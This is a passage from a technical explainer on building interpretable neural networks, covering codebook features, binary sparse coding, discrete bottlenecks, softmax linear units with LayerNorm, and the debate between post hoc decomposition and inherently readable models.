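The first is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second is a mean squared error that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Cosine similarity doesn't limit a code's length, and without this second loss the codes often grew until training became unstable. In the example, the error between (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) pulls the code outwards, while shorter activations assigned to the same code pull it back, so the code tends towards the average of the activations that use it.

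The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat $a$ as a constant in the second loss. This loss can therefore move a code towards an activation, but not the activation towards the code. (A VQ-VAE adds a "commitment" loss that moves activations towards codes.) Tamkin and colleagues found the stop-gradient important for avoiding damage to the model's abilities.

Choosing codes creates the same difficulty as DiffMask's gates, because an all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient. Nudging the activation from (3, 4) to (3.01, 4) doesn't change the codebook's output, so the components before the codebook would get no gradient to learn from. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the codebook's output directly to its input on the backward pass, as though the activation had gone through unchanged. This gradient is only approximate,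 but it worked well enough to train networks with a codebook in each of 24 layers.

The chosen codes also receive a gradient, but the others don't, so a code that no activation selects can stay unused indefinitely. In one small model with 10,000 codes per codebook, each MLP codebook had between 11 and 1,027 codes in use after training. Starting with fewer codes gave worse accuracy, so the spare codes seem to help during training.

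### What happens if the network stays frozen

Tamkin and colleagues tested how much performance depends on changing the model's own weights. The table gives next-token accuracy for two language models and the share of valid moves for a small model trained on a state machine, all with codebooks on the attention heads.

| | One-layer story model | State-machine model | 24-layer Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|---|
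| No codebooks | 59.3% | 96.8% | 50.5% |
| Codes and network trained together | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| The same, from random weights | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Only codes trained, to predict tokens | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Only codes trained, to reconstruct activations | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

Accuracy was 15 points lower for the Wikipedia model and 38 points lower for the state-machine model when the network was frozen than when everything was trained. Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each variant exhaustively, so better settings might narrow the gap, but it is very large. It suggests that sums of a few codes don't approximate the original activations well, and that fine-tuning changes the activations so that they do. Finding that a codebook model works with discrete states is therefore weak evidence that the original model did. Tamkin and colleagues write that the computation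 in these networks "is or can be made sparse", and the ablation supports the second possibility.

The state-machine model in the third row started from random weights with the codebooks in place and reached only 52.4%, even though it learns the task almost perfectly without codebooks. It may be easier to learn a task first and then adapt the solution to the codebooks, although longer training might also have helped.

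Codes fitted to a frozen network can still help people sort its activations. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and Sajjad (2025) trained a codebook to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's in models that classify film reviews, online comments and news articles. People shown the resulting concepts could guess the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from clustering. Removing the concepts also lowered a probe's accuracy by up to 93%. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) likewise fits a codebook to a single layer of a frozen model and treats the tokens assigned to each code as one concept. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks, these describe the original network, but the network doesn't have to run on them.

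### A state machine with 100 states

To check the codes against a known answer, Tamkin and colleagues built a task around a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine can move to 10 others with equal probability. A four-layer transformer reads the states digit by digit, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 appears as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. The transformer has to identify which state the digits refer to and which states can follow. Choosing the next state at random would give a valid move 10% of the time.

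| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

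They studied the model in the third row, which has codebooks everywhere and uses one code at a time. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that activate on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in one layer activates on the 0 of state 40. Other codes represent a state together with the first digit of the next one, and there are 686 such combinations. Each layer has only 128 neurons by their count, too few for each of these features to have its own.

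The researchers then treated each state code as a detector and measured its precision, the share of its activations that occur in the right state. For comparison, they set each neuron's threshold to catch as many cases as the code and took the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%. The neurons may have been at a disadvantage. The model's residual stream also has 128 dimensions, whereas a standard MLP layer in this architecture would have 512 neurons, so the researchers may have used coordinates of the layer's output instead of real neurons. Arora and colleagues later found that such coordinates make much worse units than real neurons.

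Interventions gave stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the active code with one for a different state and reran the rest of the model, averaging the results over 500 random transitions. When they did this across the MLP layers, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those of the new state. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. Several layers evidently carry the same information, so a code tested on its own could easily seem unimportant.

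Codes become less specific in later layers, where several states often share one. The states that share a code tend to have similar next digits, so Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network has moved there from identifying the state to predicting what follows. A code that looks mixed when we label it by state could therefore have a single role in prediction.

These are about the cleanest units in any of the codebook experiments, but they come from a model that gets more than a third of its moves wrong. The loss is a poor measure of this damage, since it rises by less than 8% while the share of valid moves falls by 33 percentage points. With codebooks everywhere, the model comes close to its original performance only at k = 128, where it uses as many codes at a time as the MLP output has numbers and so is hardly sparse. The attention-only model performs well at k = 1, but its MLP layers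 have no bottleneck. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a network can have clean codes throughout and still do the task well.

### Codebooks in language models

For natural text, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on children's stories and the 24-layer Pythia-410M on Wikipedia articles. On the stories, using eight codes per attention head raised the loss from 1.57 to 1.66, and the larger model's loss rose more.

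| Wikipedia model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, fine-tuned without codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, fine-tuned without codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.5% |

The model they analyzed, with k = 8, performs about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. MLP layers proved harder to compress. The model in the last row achieves a better loss by cutting each layer's output into 16 chunks and giving each chunk its own codebook. However, it uses 16 × 64 = 1,024 codes to represent 1,024 numbers, so it is less sparse. None of these models had codebooks on both kinds of component, so the MLP layers in the k = 8 model can still output any continuous vector.

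Many codes have a clear theme. In the Wikipedia model, one activates on months after a preposition, another on names beginning with B, and another on units of area. A code can also activate on a word near the relevant one. For example, a code that responds to fighting in the children's stories can activate on a nearby "the", perhaps because the network stores information in neighboring tokens and retrieves it through attention.

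To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for simple features such as years beginning with 2. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. But the researchers first chose codes that looked interpretable and then wrote patterns to match them. This favors the codes, as they acknowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence about a typical code. They also say that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance, and suggest larger codebooks as one possible remedy.

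Codebooks also slow the model down, because it has to compare every activation with thousands of codes. The 410M model's output fell from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6, or to 7.2 with a fast search library. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) names this slowdown as a drawback, along with changes to the architecture that make the model less compatible with existing tools.

### Steering by codes

If a code stands for a topic, switching it on should make the model write about that topic. Tamkin and colleagues searched the attention codebooks for codes active on more than half of the tokens in some passage, then checked the candidates by hand and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They forced these codes on at every token while the model was writing, replacing either the least similar of a head's eight codes with the topic code or all eight with copies of it.

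| Topic (Wikipedia model) | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In the story model, replacing one code per codebook made seven topics, including dragons, fire and princesses, appear in 65% to 100% of the stories. The topic often appeared only partway through the text, where it made sense. When the Wikipedia model was steered towards video games and given the opening "The war was fought", it went on to describe a game that "was released to critical acclaim". The version published in 2024 also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

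This is good evidence that the chosen codes affect the topic, but people picked them by hand, so it doesn't show that topic codes are easy to find. The scoring is also crude. A classifier looked for certain words, and the only word for video games was "game", so a text about a baseball game would count. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 texts per condition. The steered stories were often incoherent, such as one in which a big cake wants to escape and explore the world. Tamkin and colleagues didn't measure how much worse the writing got or compare their method with adding an ordinary steering vector, which doesn't change the model's weights. They argue for codes partly on the grounds of convenience, since a user doesn't have to search for the right steering strength.

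### What an on-or-off unit discards

Tamkin and colleagues contrast features as points, which are either present or absent, with features as directions, along which an activation can take any value. Codebook features are points, unlike the features in SAEs and transcoders, which are directions.

The main advantage of representing features as points is that a code is either active or inactive, so there is no activation strength to interpret. If an SAE feature is active at 0.52, it's unclear whether the property is weakly present or the activation reflects uncertainty about it. A single direction can even hold several features, if later layers respond differently to low, medium and high values. Faint activations can also carry information that people miss, because they usually label a feature from its strongest examples. Codes avoid this problem because an inactive code contributes exactly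 zero.

But some quantities are graded. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to replace each unit in a circuit with a step between two values. Some units that people could understand didn't seem to fit. One took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others grew steadily through the text so that attention would favor recent tokens. A codebook could give the first unit three codes, but it could represent the steady growth only in steps. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern but note that a network can use different codes for different levels or activate several codes at once. A reader then has to discover that the codes belong together.

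Their experiments can't separate the effect of on-or-off units from that of fine-tuning. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the small language model SmolLM2-135M without fine-tuning the model. They added an operation after TopK that sets every remaining activation to 1. Training again needs a straight-through estimator, but theirs uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth version of the step function, instead of copying the gradient unchanged.

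Ordinary transcoder features can be hard to interpret at lower activations. One feature fired on Python documentation in the top 70% of its activation range, but on all sorts of text below that. Making features binary raised the average interpretability score, but it also raised the model's loss when the transcoder was inserted, and the improvement disappeared when features were weighted by how often they fire.

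Weighting scores by how often each feature fires can reverse the result. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57 because the low-scoring feature accounts for most of the firings. Quirke and colleagues found a similar pattern in their binary transcoder. Some of its features fired very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these had fairly low scores. In the continuous version, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. They hypothesize that information once held in weak activations had moved into the binary version's frequent features.

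They call the result negative and don't recommend binary coding for most purposes. They also suspect that polysemanticity can't be eliminated, though they say they can't prove it. Their larger experiment, on SmolLM2-1.7B, favored the binary transcoder even after weighting, with scores of 0.80 against 0.66 on the fuzzing test and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection. That was a single run, so it doesn't overturn the result from three runs on the smaller model, but it makes a general conclusion premature. The scoring is also lenient. A binary feature for "search" and related words got a perfect score even though it failed to fire on several of those words in the same passages.

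Training can discourage such frequent features directly. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) penalize both the entropy of on-or-off features over a batch of 512 activations and correlations between features. They report no features that fire across unrelated inputs, and more interpretable features than the SAE variants they compared. They used their own scoring procedure, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Quirke and colleagues. They can also combine several binary features into one graded number to recover information lost in rounding, but this brings back some of what binary coding was meant to remove.

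Codebook models may have a similar problem with frequency. In a one-layer story model, Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes activate extremely often and most rarely do, much like words in a language. They didn't weight their interpretability results by frequency, so we don't know how much of the model's computation uses codes that people can interpret.

### Discrete bottlenecks in 2026

Some recent language models contain codebooks for reasons other than interpretability. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden states of neighboring tokens into a "concept" and trains the model to predict the next one. It splits each concept vector into segments, each with its own codebook. Four segments with 100 codes each would give 100 million combinations from 400 stored vectors. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) uses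 a similar set of codes but predicts a weighted mixture of them, so later layers receive a continuous vector. The weights could carry the kind of graded information that Tamkin and colleagues wanted to exclude.

Training can also make a network's wiring discrete instead of its values. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each module learns which numbers to read. Early in training it reads a soft mixture, and a falling temperature then forces it to settle on one number for each of its inputs. By the end, an attention head copies a single value from a single position, and a small MLP typically combines two numbers. A search program can then find a formula for each MLP, such as 2u + v, and the whole network becomes a short Python program. The values can stay continuous, so this design avoids the loss of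 magnitude, but the researchers applied it only to algorithmic tasks.

The closest successor to codebook features keeps the bottleneck but replaces on-or-off units with features that have signed strengths. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters in which every MLP layer can read only a sparse set of these features. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually meant unrelated things, so the researchers count each sign as a separate feature.

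They also replaced learned directions with calculated ones, because storing and searching a long list at every layer is slow. Each coordinate of a feature's direction has the same size, and its sign depends on certain digits of the feature's number in binary. The sign is plus if those digits include an even number of 1s and minus if they include an odd number. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive, while one that uses only the last digit is negative. With a suitable choice of digits, all the directions are nearly perpendicular. Training ran at about half to four fifths of the speed of an ordinary transformer, whereas learned lists made it three to 16 times slower.

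These models needed 6.7 to 9.4 times as much text as ordinary ones to reach the same loss, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training took 8 to 14 times as much compute in total. In three well-studied circuits, changing a given number of features altered the model's answers more reliably than it did with SAEs on ordinary models. The MLP layers have to use these features, since they have no other input, but the features were still harder for a language model to describe. They scored 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of SAE.

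## Softmax linear units: an activation function for readable neurons

A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is an activation function designed to make a feature more likely to get its own neuron during training. Unlike codebooks, which add new units and pass only those to later layers, it keeps the network's own neurons and changes the function they compute. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in June 2022. They had made very little progress in understanding the MLP neurons of ordinary transformers, and they expected superposition to be easier to prevent during training than to untangle afterwards.

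### Making neurons compete

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is nearly 1 for large positive inputs and nearly 0 for large negative ones, so GeLU behaves like a smoothed ReLU and acts on each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which converts all the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1:

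$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share, so a large input to one neuron reduces the other neurons' shares. The table compares the two functions on a layer with four neurons.

| Input | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
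| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

In the first row, the active neuron's share is $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or 0.948, which gives an output of 4 × 0.948 = 3.79. In the second row, each strong neuron has a share of $e^4/(2e^4+2e)$, or 0.476, and each weak one has 0.024. The strong neurons roughly halve each other's output, and together they reduce the weak ones' output to almost nothing. In the last two rows, every neuron has a share of a quarter.

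The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, and GeLU leaves both nearly unchanged. SoLU keeps 95% of the first vector's length but only 25% of the second's. A feature on a single neuron can therefore affect later layers much more strongly than the same feature spread over four.

In a real layer, each neuron competes with thousands of others. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have an input of 0, that one needs an input of about 8 to get half of the total. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues split each layer across several processors, and neurons competed only with others on the same processor. Informal tests suggested that this made little difference.

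### What it cost, and how LayerNorm recovered the loss

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop, because a layer that can't overlap its features can represent fewer of them.

Elhage and colleagues then added a second step after SoLU, called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

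$$\text{LN}(v) = \frac{v - \mu(v)}{\sigma(v)}.$$

(It also applies a learned scale and shift to each entry, which don't affect the argument below.) They hoped this would keep activations at a reasonable scale and make training easier, and performance recovered almost completely.

To measure the recovery, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of SoLU and GeLU models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They expressed each difference in loss as a difference in model size, so a SoLU model that did as well as a GeLU model twice as large would score 2. All the SoLU models scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. On tests of specific abilities, SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with no overall trend. SoLU models might do slightly better with tuning, because they were trained with the settings used for the GeLU models.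 SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

Even if SoLU and GeLU models perform equally well, their hidden layers may not carry equally useful information. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested this by "stitching", which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's late layers through a trained linear map. They used small open models with three or four layers. At every layer where they joined the models, early SoLU layers followed by late GeLU layers had a higher loss than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers.

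That explanation is plausible, but the late layers may explain some of the difference. When Brown and colleagues stitched identical models together, the SoLU pairs had a lower loss than the GeLU pairs, so late SoLU layers may be more tolerant of stitching. The largest of these models had only 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues say it isn't obvious that the result would hold at a much larger scale.

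### Why LayerNorm restores what SoLU suppresses

If we multiply a vector by a positive number $\alpha$, its mean and its standard deviation are both multiplied by $\alpha$. The two factors cancel, so $\text{LN}(\alpha v) = \text{LN}(v)$. The softmax denominator is a single positive number shared by the whole layer, which means that it cancels too:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \odot e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \text{LN}(x \odot e^{x}).$$

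Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The LayerNorm cancels the denominator, so the denominator doesn't affect the model's predictions. It does change the activations that people look at, because Elhage and colleagues take these from before the LayerNorm. They point out that one could train the same network with $x e^x$ as the activation function. The exponential still favors strong neurons over weak ones, but the layer's output no longer shrinks when activity is spread across many neurons.

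Suppose one feature gives neuron 1 an input of 4, and another gives neurons 2 and 3 an input of 1 each.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out only | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

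After SoLU, the vector for the spread-out feature is about a seventh as long as the vector for the concentrated one. LayerNorm then gives both a length of 2, which restores the spread-out feature to full strength. When both features are present, however, the spread-out one nearly disappears. The gap between neurons 3 and 4, which later layers would use to detect it, shrinks from 2 to 0.03.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present. Features that are not aligned have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, and LayerNorm then amplifies their small activations. The model would therefore still be able to use superposition despite SoLU.

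### Rating 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues took 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from a GeLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They took another 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660.

Three members of the team rated the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the tokens shaded by its activation. They had one to two minutes to look for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

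In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of GeLU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. The 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between its GeLU and SoLU counterparts, so the LayerNorm may account for part of the gain.

With 240 neurons of each kind, the gain in the smaller models is much too large to be chance. The result for the 64-layer models, about 25 neurons against 20, is far less certain. It is consistent with no gain and, just barely, with the same 25-point gain as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in very large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes. They also suggest that SoLU itself may work less well in deep models.

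The shading may have made SoLU neurons look cleaner than they were. Suppose a neuron has an input of 8 on one token and 4 on another. With GeLU, the second activation is half as large, so its shading is clearly visible. With SoLU, if the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, the second activation is about 1/109 as large and the token looks blank. The raters would see a tidier pattern from the same inputs.

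One rater's results fit this explanation. That rater passed about 20% of GeLU neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons. After the unblinding, the team had the impression that this rater had been less willing to ignore small activations, which SoLU shrinks.

The raters also saw only passages in which the neuron fired, so they had little chance to notice if it failed to fire on similar text. For example, a neuron that seemed to respond to phrases about music might not have fired on most such phrases.

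### What the readable neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally, starting with the one-layer model. There, an MLP neuron affects the output only by directly raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens, so its weights (leaving aside the LayerNorm) show which tokens it promotes. One neuron fires on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. As we would expect, it promotes fragments of mixed-case text and makes common English words less likely.

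Bricken and colleagues later trained a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary one-layer model and found a base64 feature that no single neuron matched. The closest neuron had a correlation of only 0.18 with the feature and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. This model and the SoLU model had somewhat different training data and architectures, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that the SoLU neuron represented something that other language models also represent, and that SoLU made it visible without a second network.

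In the larger models, the neurons' roles seemed to depend on their depth:

- Early neurons often join tokens into words. One fires on the "ing" of "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Others distinguish the uses of a single token, such as "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, or "<" in Python and HTML.
- Middle neurons often represent more abstract properties. One fires on numbers only when they count people.
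- Late neurons often split words back into tokens. To help write "stragglers", one fires on "st" and promotes "rag". Another helps to write "nappies" by firing on "n" and promoting "app".

Elhage and colleagues call the early and late roles "de-tokenization" and "re-tokenization". They also saw neurons "split" as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

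The early neurons were the biggest surprise, because the team had made almost no progress on them in ordinary models despite considerable effort. However, the team selected these examples from an exploration and didn't systematically compare SoLU models with GeLU ones. Elhage and colleagues say they don't have much confidence in their account of most individual neurons.

### Features hidden in small activations

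If LayerNorm lets hidden features through, a neuron's activations should fit its apparent role less consistently after the LayerNorm than before it. To test this, Elhage and colleagues collected text examples from across neurons' activation ranges at both points. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the examples from after the LayerNorm didn't fit the neuron's apparent role, especially among weak activations.

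One team member checked this more carefully for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description, and found that weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, so his expectations could have influenced the result, but the team thought the effect was so striking that it was probably real.

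In the four-neuron example, LayerNorm multiplies differences between activations by about 5.5 when only the spread-out feature is present, but by 0.6 when only the concentrated one is. A weak activation on unrelated text can therefore have a considerable effect if no other neuron is strongly active at that point.

This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a complete account of a model, because someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily miss the hidden features and think they understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than in an ordinary model. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets the hidden features as a sign that constraints on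 individual layers may not remove the pressure on a network to use superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also treat the episode as evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed overlapping features and recovered when LayerNorm allowed them again. They call this evidence circumstantial, and LayerNorm may instead have improved performance by making training easier, which was their original reason for adding it. They now believe that superposition accounts for at least part of the recovery, but they don't say how much.

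### The trouble with the strongest examples

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has a single role *when it fires strongly*. The researchers had hoped this would be a good guide to the neuron's behavior in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when someone is trying to make strong activations look clean. SoLU does this by enlarging the gap between strong and weak activations. The researchers no longer consider the method a good guide for designing architectures.

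In their 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues changed the procedure to avoid this problem. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled text from all of them, and had a blinded rater score each interval separately. Learned features scored far higher than neurons on this stricter test, but their weak activations were less consistent than their strong ones. For example, 98% of the tokens that strongly activated one Arabic-script feature were in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those that barely activated it. So some inconsistency among weak activations is normal even for units that people consider good.

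Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report that they also tried much stricter limits on activity, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in these models because a feature can't be spread over several neurons, but many of the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.

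Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a language model in which every neuron has a single role. But their example depends on having fewer neurons than features, so it doesn't rule out large improvements from making layers much wider. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues uses much wider layers and replaces SoLU's soft competition with an exact limit on the number of active neurons.

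### How much of the result survives

The blinded rating still supports the narrower claim that, in models with up to about 12 billion parameters, SoLU with LayerNorm made it easier to find a quick description of what strongly activates a neuron, with almost no loss of performance. The rating doesn't show how many neurons have only one role. Elhage and colleagues also caution that the gain may depend on other details of their models, such as the mix of attention types and the large share of books in the training data.

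Later work gives some support to the idea that the activation function affects how readable neurons seem. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatically written descriptions. But Bricken and colleagues point out that OpenAI's scoring used a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. For units that rarely fire on random text, this mainly tests whether a description distinguishes strong activations from zero. Much like the SoLU ratings, these units' scores therefore barely test whether the description fits weaker activations.

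SoLU models have also served as test cases for other methods. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer to develop a method that represents a neuron's behavior as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method is of limited use because SoLU models are uncommon, and that it fails to explain more complex neurons in later layers.

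The case for SoLU has also weakened because ordinary neurons now look better than they did in 2022, as Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap argue. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's effect comes from its strong activations in a recent model without SoLU. If this is true more generally, judging neurons by their strongest examples may be more reasonable than it seemed in 2023. It may not hold for SoLU models, because their LayerNorm can amplify weak activations. Researchers could test this by removing the weak activations from a SoLU model and measuring how much its loss rises.

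## Decomposing afterwards or building it in

The debate over whether to explain finished models or train readable ones is older than any of the four methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for training readable ones. Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that consist of a second, simpler model trained to imitate the original. The second model can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

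Explanations of language models do no better. The pruned CodeLlama circuits disagreed with the full model about as often, and the replacement model built from a cross-layer transcoder disagreed with its original model much more often on a fairly hard set of prompts.

An approximation can closely match a model's outputs and still rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that uses only age and criminal record. The toy transcoder that memorized a common input had the same fault, since it produced the right outputs without computing them the way the original model did.

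Rudin would rather replace black-box models with interpretable ones. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She argues that simple models often lose little or no accuracy on data like this, where each variable already means something. She accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision.

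Only part of this argument carries over to language models. Researchers can check a transcoder or a mask by changing the original network and seeing whether the predicted effect follows, which is hard to do with a secret model like COMPAS. Reading a network's own neurons doesn't involve a second model. Since no short list of rules can write a computer program, we can only find out by experiment how much performance a language model must lose to be readable.

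One argument for post hoc methods is that people already use models that nobody trained to be interpretable. If one of these models does something dangerous, investigators need to explain that model, because an interpretable model trained afterwards on the same data might not have the same fault.

### Why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning

The toy-model research of 2022 suggested three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, use dictionary learning (a family of methods that includes SAEs) to find the features of ordinary models, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues initially thought the first was possible if they accepted a large loss of performance, and even a model too weak for practical use would have been valuable for research. By 2023, they had concluded that training models without superposition was "fundamentally non-viable".

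They supported this with the example of a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. The loss measures how uncertain the model remains about which feature is present, given whether the neuron fired. It is lower if the neuron fires on A or B than if it fires only on A, because a neuron that fires half the time removes the most uncertainty. This is true whether or not the features it groups have anything in common.

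This result depends on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens. Bricken and colleagues point out that with squared error, the two kinds of neuron can do equally well. Suppose the model has to output four numbers, 1 for the correct token and 0 for each of the others. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A exactly right and otherwise outputs ⅓ for each of the other three tokens. The error is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔ on three quarters of the inputs and 0 on the rest, or ½ on average. If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always outputs ½ for each of two tokens, so the error is (½)² + (½)² = ½ on every input.

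SAEs train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues could hope that sparsity would give an SAE clean features even though it hadn't given a language model clean neurons.

Their argument against architectural changes weakens as the number of neurons grows. The table extends their example to more neurons and gives the lowest possible loss.

| Neurons | Each neuron fires on one feature | No restriction, one neuron active at a time | No restriction, several active at once |
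|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

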